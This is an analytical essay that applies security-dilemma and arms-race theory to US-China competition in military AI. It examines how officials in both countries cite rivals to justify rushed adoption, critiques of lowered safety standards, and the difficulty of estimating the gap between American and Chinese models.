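# The security dilemma in military AI and its effect on the allocation of computing power

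## The security dilemma, arms races and military AI: the basic ideas

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, whatever the first state intended. The other state then takes steps of its own, and both can end up spending more and fearing more than before. Since the mid-2010s, many analysts have described the competition between the United States and China over military uses of artificial intelligence as an arms race. The security dilemma is a standard explanation of how such a race can begin between governments that want only to defend themselves.

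### Origins of the idea

The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from a condition that scholars call anarchy, in which groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack or domination, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and treated the nuclear standoff of his day as an extreme case. Weapons can set it off, and the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) also lists military alerts and new alliances as triggers.

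The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, but he was gloomier. According to *‘To Put Oneself into the other Fellow’s Place’* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion. He traced the trouble to fear and human sinfulness more than to the lack of a world government. The distinction matters for policy because, if the situation is the cause, treaties and inspections can at least change it.

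Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, developed the idea in much more detail. He compared states with householders, who can protect themselves from burglars by putting bars on the windows or moving to a safer street without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, British ministers saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument,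 but thought the British often overlooked that their own navy held German trade and colonies hostage in every quarrel.

Explaining one's good intentions does not solve the problem. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a rival who believes them has to plan for whoever replaces them. Jervis also argued that leaders who know their own arms are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows it too, and so they read any objection as a sign of bad intent. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said of any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, no Soviet objection could count as evidence of Soviet fear.

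Jervis thought the security dilemma was more severe for some pairs of states than for others. Its severity depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell them apart. It also depends on how long a state can wait before responding to a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on all sides. How states perceive each other also matters. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

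Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. The Anglo-French case seems to count against such a strong claim, though the two countries had good relations because they shared an enemy. If Rosato is right, the features of a particular technology can do little to prevent competition, whereas on Jervis's account they can make a good deal of difference.

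### The spiral model and the deterrence model

A government that faces an armed rival has to decide whether to pressure or conciliate it. In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how that choice goes wrong, which MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compare.

In the spiral model, a government puts pressure on a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The government decides that it was too mild and presses harder, and the rival hardens again. Two countries with only minor differences can come close to war this way, or go to war. The model implies that the government should conciliate its rival.

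In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. A government gives way, hoping for goodwill, and the rival concludes that threats work and makes further demands. When the government then decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe it, pushes too far and sets off a war that neither side expected. On this view, a government should stand firm from the start.

The same act can therefore reduce the danger or increase it. If one country halts work on an autonomous attack drone and the spiral model fits, its rival has less to fear and can slow down too. If the deterrence model fits, the rival keeps working and takes the lead. British policy in the 1930s shows how much harm can follow from misjudging which model applies. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, British leaders tended to think that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate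 grievances. Jervis judged their policy well designed for a Germany that was content with the existing order. Germany was not content with it, and the policy helped to destroy Europe.

Several kinds of error can feed a spiral. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, leaders may think circumstances forced them to take harsh measures and assume that their rival sees this, so they mistake the rival's reaction for unprovoked malice. Patriotic schoolbooks that leave out the nation's past injuries to others have a similar effect. The belief that threatened states usually give in can also feed a spiral, because they often resist.

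Rational states can also fall into a spiral. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser treated the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, because states that seek only security can still end up competing and straining their relations. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes separates the two, reserving "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception. The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. Better information and franker talks should help where leaders have misread each other, but talk alone will probably do much less where they have read each other correctly and still feel unsafe. In that case, states also have to change their weapons or the way their armed forces deploy them.

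### States that seek security and states that seek gain

Which model applies depends largely on what the rival wants. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) distinguished "greedy", or gain-seeking, states, which want to expand for reasons beyond their own safety, from "not-greedy", or security-seeking, states, which would expand only if their safety seemed to require it. Reassurance can make a security-seeking state less hostile, because its hostility comes from fear. A gain-seeking state would see reassurance as a chance to expand.

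The deterrence model, as Glaser described it, assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender means no harm, and treats any concession as weakness. Some rivals fit that description, but Glaser argued that the two models together leave out other types, especially states that are both greedy and insecure. Pressure makes such a state more afraid, and concessions encourage it to seek more. A defender would do best to build, if it can, forces that protect what it has without threatening what the rival has.

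A security-seeking state may still start a war because it thinks its survival is at stake, and its neighbours may need to deter it. Aggressive behaviour is therefore not enough to establish a state's motive. Historians have argued that Germany wanted expansion and deliberately provoked the war of 1914. Glaser pointed out that this would not refute the spiral model unless they also showed that insecurity had not driven Germany's interest in war. Similarly, a government's announcement that it wants to lead the world in military AI is not enough to establish its motive, since both frightened and ambitious governments make such announcements.

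The MIT OpenCourseWare notes argue that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it has large aims, because that state is only testing whether others have noticed. A state that forgets its own aggressive acts will see firmness as an attack, so conciliation may be safer.

The political scientist Randall Schweller has argued that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, and a note in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* records the disagreement. His position makes sense if the greed is certain and obvious to everyone, but in practice governments have to guess. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applied this problem to present American policy. If China and Russia are greedy, the standard prescription is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and weaken both rivals economically and politically.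 If they are insecure, American policymakers have to ask whether those same measures will make things worse.

### Arms races and parallel modernisation

An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by two or more rivals, each responding to the other. One example is the Anglo-German naval race, in which British alarm at the growth of the German fleet led to a costly contest in building dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the period. When two armed forces build up without responding to each other, the process is called parallel modernisation. This can happen because old equipment wears out, manufacturers lobby their own governments, and a new technology becomes good enough to buy at about the same time in several countries.

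An arms race and two countries arming for separate reasons look identical on a chart of spending. In an arms race, one side would have bought less, bought later or bought something different if the other had held back. Evidence of this might come from the timing of decisions, from internal documents, or from purchases that make sense only as a response to a particular foreign system. Whether there is a race is especially hard to establish for AI, because commercial companies have improved the technology for reasons that have little to do with war. An American general and a Chinese one may both want it this year simply because it did not work last year. If that is the only reason, restraint by one country will not slow the other.

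An arms race is not always a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asked whether a build-up is the best available way for a state to protect itself, and accepted that sometimes it is. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprinted, shows this reasoning applied to rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain. If both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The writer therefore favoured building, but did not mention that neither side might build. Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

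### Military AI and the compute it needs

Military AI is AI used by or made for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Much of it has nothing to do with weapons. Staff use language models to draft, translate and search documents, and maintenance units use predictive software to decide which parts to replace. In intelligence work, software sorts more images and intercepted messages than analysts could look at. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. Commanders can use AI to compare plans or suggest targets, and cyber units can use it to find software flaws to repair or exploit.

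The most autonomous military systems are vehicles and weapons that navigate or select targets with little or no human help. The US warship *Sea Hunter*, for instance, can operate at sea for long periods without a crew. Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so counts of them vary by source.

All of this depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

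Running the finished model also takes compute, because the chips have to work through the parameters again for every fragment of every answer. A model that uses all its parameters each time needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment, so one with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations to produce a short word. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per fragment. A single answer takes little compute, but an agency that screens video around the clock, or gives a model to a hundred thousand staff, keeps chips busy all day for as long as the service lasts. A drone usually carries its own small chip and needs no data centre in flight, but its developers may well have needed one to train the software.

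Military data centres often use the same kinds of chips as hospitals, universities and companies. Military purchases may therefore cause displacement, meaning civilian use of compute that does not happen because military buyers took the capacity.

### From fear of a rival to claims on compute

Besides building more of a dangerous technology, governments can pursue nonproliferation or arms limits. Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to more states or groups. For AI, the main examples are export controls on advanced chips and the protection of model weights, the files of trained parameters that a thief with enough chips could copy and run. Arms limits are restraints that rivals accept on their own forces, by treaty or informal understanding. A classic example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which temporarily halted a naval arms race among the victors of the First World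 War.

Nonproliferation and arms limits, which people often discuss together, require different things of a government. A state can pursue nonproliferation while building up its own arms as fast as it likes, and a country subject to an export control may well see it as a hostile act. Arms limits restrict a state's own freedom to some extent, and they make sense only if it expects its rival to comply.

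If a security dilemma is at work in military AI, its effects should be traceable from one government's fears to another's budget, and from there to the electorate and the data centre. Each link is a separate claim, and any of them can fail while the others hold. For example, officials may cite a rival to win money for something they would have bought anyway, and other governments may not respond to a programme justified in this way.

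1. **Estimate of the rival.** Officials form a view of what another country has or is building, usually from incomplete evidence.
2. **Justification.** They use that view to argue for money and authority. An argument is rival-based when its main premise is what an adversary has, is building or might build.
3. **Programme.** Armed forces buy or develop a system, which may or may not match the threat that officials described.
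4. **The rival's response.** The other government notices and changes its own plans. Without this link there is parallel modernisation and no race.
5. **Public support for limits.** Talk of AI threats raises threat salience, which is how prominent a threat is in a person's mind when that person judges a policy. The effect could be more support for nonproliferation and arms limits, or more support for arming.
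6. **Claims on compute.** The programmes need chips, data centres and power. Military buyers may pay for new capacity or take capacity that civilians would otherwise have used, and only the second is displacement.

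## How governments use rivals to justify military AI

Officials who want money or authority for military AI often point to a foreign rival. Their argument usually has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival has a dangerous AI capability or soon will have one.
2. Falling behind that rival would be intolerable.
3. Delay is riskier than haste.
4. Therefore the state should build now.

Intelligence agencies can test the first premise, at least in principle. The second depends on what the rival would do with an advantage, which depends on whether it is greedy or frightened. The third compares two risks, so anyone who asserts it should have some idea of the size of both. Someone who accepts all three premises must still assume that building will leave the state safer once the rival has reacted. Both the British army memorandum of 1903 on Persian railways and recent American directives on military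 AI leave out the possibility that neither side builds.

### A case built on weakness

Congress formed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on federal policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* in the commission's final report, published in March 2021, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

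On the first premise, they called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The report credited China with the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. The letter offers little evidence for these judgements, which is normal for a cover letter to a 756-page report.

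Schmidt and Work gave two reasons for the second premise. They thought the United States could not defend itself against AI-enabled attacks without using AI widely itself, and they feared that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression would spread. The commission also wrote that "adversaries are determined to turn AI capabilities against us", in a passage that HSToday reproduced. A government that believes this about its adversaries' motives has little reason to consider whether they are acting out of fear.

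The third premise draws on Henry Kissinger's idea that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete. But it does not help anyone choose among the possible moves, and people who act on little knowledge should expect to get some of them wrong. If anything, it favours early steps that a government can easily reverse.

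The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and it recommended $40 billion for federal AI research. Schmidt and Work also suggested spending about $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. Their premise for this, that most of the world's cutting-edge chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China, was much easier to check. It is a reason to build chip factories in the United States however good Chinese military AI turns out to be.

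### The memorandum of January 2026

Five years later, the Trump administration reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in bringing AI into its military and had established this lead during President Trump's first term. The commission published its warning within weeks of the end of that term. Both statements can be true, since a country can be ahead of its rivals and still be badly prepared, but they describe the same moment very differently.

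Hegseth did not argue for the first premise. He referred to "AI-enabled adversaries" without naming a country or describing a foreign system, though the memorandum has a classified annex that may give more detail. In public, he explained the race by saying that American companies were improving commercial AI ever faster. That explanation does not depend on what any rival does, so it seems to describe parallel modernisation more than an arms race.

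Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, measured progress in the same way, promising that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) reports his view that the department had historically used too little AI. His concern seems to be that the department lags behind American firms.

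Hegseth stated the third premise as an instruction. "Speed wins", he wrote, and he told the department to treat the dangers of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. Imperfect alignment might produce a misleading summary in an office assistant, but in software that helps to choose targets it might contribute to a strike on the wrong building. Hegseth applied the same ranking to both cases without estimating the risks of delay or of imperfect alignment. The closest he came to giving a reason was calling cycle time (how long each round of development and updating takes) and adoption rates "decisive variables" in the AI era. That may well be true of drone tactics, which change from month to month, but it may not be true of every system a military buys.

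He then turned the premise into procedure:

- The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute.
- Officials must treat test and evaluation rules, certification and data restrictions as potential "blockers", and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
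- Project leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy and update their systems.

The public text requires measures of speed, use and mission impact, but not a count of errors or accidents. A project leader who has to show speed every month has a much stronger reason to hurry than to look for faults.

Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. The last column of the table rates how much each project's stated purpose depends on a rival.

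| Project | Purpose | Does the purpose depend on a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technologists look for new ways to fight with AI and against it | Yes, since an opponent's AI is part of the problem |
| Agent Network | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, help to manage battles from planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it | Partly; any armed opponent would do |
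| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-driven simulation | Yes; Hegseth wanted to stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries" |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes weapons in hours | Yes, since it needs foreign systems to study |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed postures and more on "dynamic pressure" | Yes, since deterrence needs someone to deter |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million civilian and military staff | No |
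| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | No |

The last two could save staff time even without military rivals, and a buyer could defend them on that ground alone. Hegseth makes them more urgent than their own purposes would by including them in a package that he justifies as a race.

### The same conclusion from a lead

The commission urged speed because China was close and America was unready, while Hegseth urged it because America was ahead. These reasons are compatible, since a leader can lose a lead and may want to use the time before a rival catches up. But if weakness and strength both lead to a call for speed, the estimate of the rival has little effect on the decision. Neither the letter nor the memorandum indicates what a government would have to learn about China before it slowed down.

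President Trump's directives of June 2026 also start from the premise that the United States is ahead. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by claiming that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI. Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises "technological overmatch against every adversary", a military term for superiority so large that an opponent cannot fight back effectively. This makes the second premise much more demanding, because a government that wants overmatch will not tolerate even equality.

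In NSPM-11, Trump wrote that competitors had continued to field AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave no example and named no competitor, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* places the directive in a wider agenda of keeping technological dominance over China. Trump also sensibly ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, but he pushed for speed without waiting for the results.

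Much of NSPM-11 is about domestic complaints. Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy and for dependence on single suppliers, and he wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. The memorandum mentions foreign competitors in a sentence that begins "Meanwhile". Mentioning them makes an argument about American procurement rules more urgent, but many of the complaints would apply without foreign competition.

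NSPM-11 is more cautious about speed than Hegseth's memorandum. Trump required agencies to ensure that their AI systems are reliable and controllable, kept commanders accountable for lawful use, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, nonetheless describes the directive as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 does require testing, which Hegseth had listed among the possible obstacles. But it sets no failure rate above which an agency must keep a system out of service, so much depends on the testing methods that officials write.

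### Chinese official reasons

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, made its case for catching up in its AI development plan of July 2017. Developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, the council wrote, while China's own security situation had become more complex (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It concluded that China had to take the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage". The council admitted that China still trailed in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it set 2030 as the date for becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

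Four years later, Schmidt and Work cited China's plans and its ambition to lead the world as reasons for American action. Each side based its case partly on the other's published intentions, without having to describe a working weapon.

The State Council also had domestic reasons for the plan. It wanted AI for hospitals, farms, traffic and the care of old people, and hoped that AI would give a slowing economy new momentum. In a short section on military-civilian integration, it called for AI in command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming). The council put less stress on avoiding delay than Hegseth did. It wanted AI to develop vigorously but also to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it did not treat delay as a greater risk than error. The comparison is loose, since a plan for a whole economy and a defence secretary's orders serve different purposes.

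The key term in writing from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is "intelligentized" warfare, in which every part of a campaign uses AI, autonomous systems and large-scale data analysis. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces how the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's National Defense University, made this the main model of future war. The older concept, "informatized" warfare, had shaped PLA thinking since the 1990s.

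Outside analysts measure China's military aims against the United States. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping and say that the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. Kania (2021) also concluded, in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, that the PLA wanted to equal and overtake the American military.

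Some PLA writers point to American operations. In April 2026, *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper, ran a commentary that urged faster adoption of AI and cited its use in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentary described a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare. Here the first premise rests on a rival's public actions, which are better evidence than a strategy paper, although a newspaper commentary cannot establish how much AI contributed to the campaign.

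Other writers justify military AI with little reference to a rival. Chai Shan, a military author, wrote in the same newspaper in September 2025 that air warfare would become "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". If the change is inevitable, the technology is reason enough to prepare. Hegseth argued similarly when he wrote that AI would redefine military affairs within a decade. The Washington Times (2026) presented Chai's article to American readers as an "internal Chinese military report", although the newspaper that published it has been publicly distributed since 1987.

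Another article from *PLA Daily*, which Chinascope summarises in *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, urges planners to shape future war rather than merely react to conflict. If this is meant literally, American restraint would not necessarily satisfy that ambition.

It is hard to know how much weight to give such articles. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 article from the same newspaper, notes that editors check the newspaper's contents against military and party positions. The articles are therefore good evidence of what officers may say in print, but weaker evidence of why the PLA bought a particular system. PLA authors can express some doubt about AI. The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes the view of Wang Ronghui, a PLA scholar who accepts that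 AI makes fighting more efficient but insists that winning takes human initiative and creativity. Other PLA authors worry about bad data, malfunction and loss of human control.

The argument for military AI differs greatly between Russia and Ukraine. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came out ahead. He offered no estimate of any rival's progress, so his argument relied almost entirely on the power that AI would give the leader. Ukraine's armed forces can point to what Russia is already doing, without having to forecast what it might do. Russian jamming cuts the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, and AI software can let a drone finish its flight without that link.

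### Protecting networks and seeking dominance

Some of the reasons governments give are defensive. In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave agencies 30 days to make the cyber defence of government and military systems a priority. He also ordered a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and wanted better security tools to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He cited theft by foreign adversaries and told prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI to break into computers.

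This justification depends little on the first premise. A hospital should repair its software whether the likely intruder is a Chinese intelligence officer or a ransomware gang. Similar reasoning applies to defence against drones. Schmidt and Work warned that states, criminals and terrorists would combine AI software with commercial drones, and a military base needs some protection from such drones even if relations with China are excellent.

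Hegseth's reasons were mostly offensive. He wanted AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient" and to secure "Military AI Dominance". These aims are relative to a rival's strength. The United States and China could both have well-protected hospitals, but they cannot both be dominant, so either government's promise of dominance implies that the other country will be inferior. There is also no obvious point at which a government has enough dominance, since any improvement by its rival reduces it.

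Official texts often move from the need for defense to the need for broader AI capabilities. In the executive order, Trump tied cybersecurity to "global AI dominance", and the policy statement that promises to harden networks also promises to cultivate "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". Schmidt and Work moved from the need to defend against AI attacks to a need for "ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms". This step may be right, but it needs an argument. A tool that repairs software protects directly against cyber attacks, unlike a better drone swarm. Even the repair tool can help an attacker, because anyone who knows of a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it.

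The NSPM-11 directive requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This adds the military's own suppliers to the threats that agencies must guard against.

### Companies and the charge of "safety revisionism"

AI executives also use the argument about rivals. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, examined its effects in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Their examples include a January 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about keeping America's AI advantage over China, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Another is an essay on the "nuclear-level risk" of superintelligent AI by Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, director of the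 Center for AI Safety.

Companies can gain when governments cite rivals to justify military AI. The members of the 2021 commission included the chief executive of Oracle, Amazon's incoming chief executive, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. These companies know the technology better than most officials do, and their warnings may be true, but their financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence of the threat.

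Khlaaf and West argue that talk of a race with China has helped companies lower safety standards, a process they call "safety revisionism". They start from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop this kind of analysis during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks that people accept in ordinary life. Even in the middle of a nuclear arms race, Starr thought that engineers should calculate such risks and that, in a democracy, the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

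Khlaaf and West say AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. A "safety case" used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of failure they would accept. Engineers in other fields do specify this, and under the strictest of four common grades, safety equipment may fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed.

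The term "red-teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. In cybersecurity it meant staging an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff could detect and respond to the intruders. AI developers use it to mean trying to make a model produce harmful answers. This is worth doing, but it does not show how often the model will misread an intercepted message in wartime.

Khlaaf and West think that a military that skips tests to stay ahead of China could leave its systems more vulnerable to Chinese attack. Someone who tampers with a commercial model's parameters, or with the public data used to train it, might affect every military system built on it. Khlaaf and West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

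Their account of motive is weaker. They describe the arms race as a pretext, but the public essays they cite cannot show that the writers did not believe what they wrote. The *Wall Street Journal* article mainly argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips, not for relaxing tests at home. A February 2025 speech by Vice President JD Vance, which they quote, is a better example. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

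Hegseth's memorandum came nine months after their paper and fits its criticism more closely than any evidence then available to them. He treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, cited a race as the reason, and created a board to waive requirements. But the memorandum is a statement of policy and does not by itself show that any system was fielded in a less safe condition.

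### When the threat is real

Defenders of the argument reply that it is sound if the threat is real. Schmidt and Work expected AI to be a weapon of first resort in future wars and thought a military without it could not protect the country. Chinese sources give some support to the claim of a threat. The 2017 plan states the ambition to lead, and PLA writers openly call for faster adoption. How far Chinese capabilities have kept up with these ambitions is harder to judge, but a defence ministry would be careless to ignore the ambitions.

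Soldiers can die because caution delayed a useful system, as well as because the military deployed a bad one too early. Khlaaf and West concede that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risk, but they do not explain what a military should do about an armed opponent in the meantime. The nuclear precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because a government could postpone a power station without risking military defeat.

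The defenders are right that naming a rival does not discredit an argument. But a real threat establishes only the first premise, and the third has to be true of the particular system the government wants to rush. Suppose American intelligence learned that the PLA would soon have AI able to find flaws in the software the US military uses to move supplies. That would be a good reason to rush out an AI tool that searches for the same flaws, even an unreliable one, because a false alarm would waste only an engineer's afternoon. Untested targeting software would do nothing for the supply system and could kill the wrong people, so the same intelligence would be a poor reason to rush it. Repaired supply software would also give Beijing much less to fear than a new targeting system would, and so less reason to build a targeting system of its own.

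## How rival capability is estimated and how the estimates go wrong

A rival's capability in military AI is unusually hard to estimate because much of it is software, which an army can copy onto a thousand computers overnight without any outsider noticing. A warship, by contrast, takes years to build and shows up in photographs.

### What analysts can see

Published models are the easiest part of a rival's capability to examine. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so American testers can run the models on their own machines. Chips are harder to trace. Analysts can estimate China's stock from sales and customs records, but smuggling makes the total uncertain, and the total does not show how many chips the armed forces use. Patent filings and tenders sometimes help. Reuters journalists found 35 patent filings that referred to Nvidia's A100, a chip under American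 export restrictions, according to The Decoder. They also found demand for Huawei chips among PLA-affiliated organisations, but could not verify all the tenders collected by an outside research group, BusinessWorld reported.

Parades and factories reveal less about a rival's military AI than they seem to, because a drone with poor software looks the same as one with good software. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the Beijing parade of September 2025, where the PLA showed aerial and underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Spectators could see the aircraft, but not whether one could find a target by itself. Satellite photographs and suppliers' accounts may likewise indicate how many drones a plant ships, but not how well their software works.

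Outsiders see very little of classified systems, or of how well an armed force has connected its AI to its sensors and weapons. China has also tightened control over information about what its military buys. According to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, analysts at the security company Recorded Future could often see that the PLA was buying generative models and servers, but not what for. The PLA itself probably does not know how the systems would perform in combat, since China has not fought a war in more than four decades.

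### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most public estimates of the AI gap compare commercial models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and expresses the gap as the time by which Chinese models trail American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published of its own lag.

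Stanford University's 2026 AI Index includes results from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Business Today reported the results in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute ran on one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, using cyber tasks.

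| Source | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best models of each country on a combined index | China behind by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with the frontier | 3 to 6 months behind |
| Stanford, reported by Business Today | March 2026 | Best models of each country on users' votes | American lead of 2.7% |
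| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the newest cyber-capable models | "Significantly below" |

Stanford researchers concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Both findings can be right, because two models may answer everyday questions about equally well, and so win about as many votes, while one is much better at long programming tasks. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that the measured gap ran from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the metric.

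Capability scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145 points (plausible range 140 to 153) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 152 points (149 to 157). The ranges overlap, so a difference between two models' scores can be partly noise.

Developers' own figures need more caution. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The British and American government testers, who chose their own tasks, were much less impressed with its cyber skills. The SPAR researchers estimated that self-reported scores are about five percentage points too high and found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

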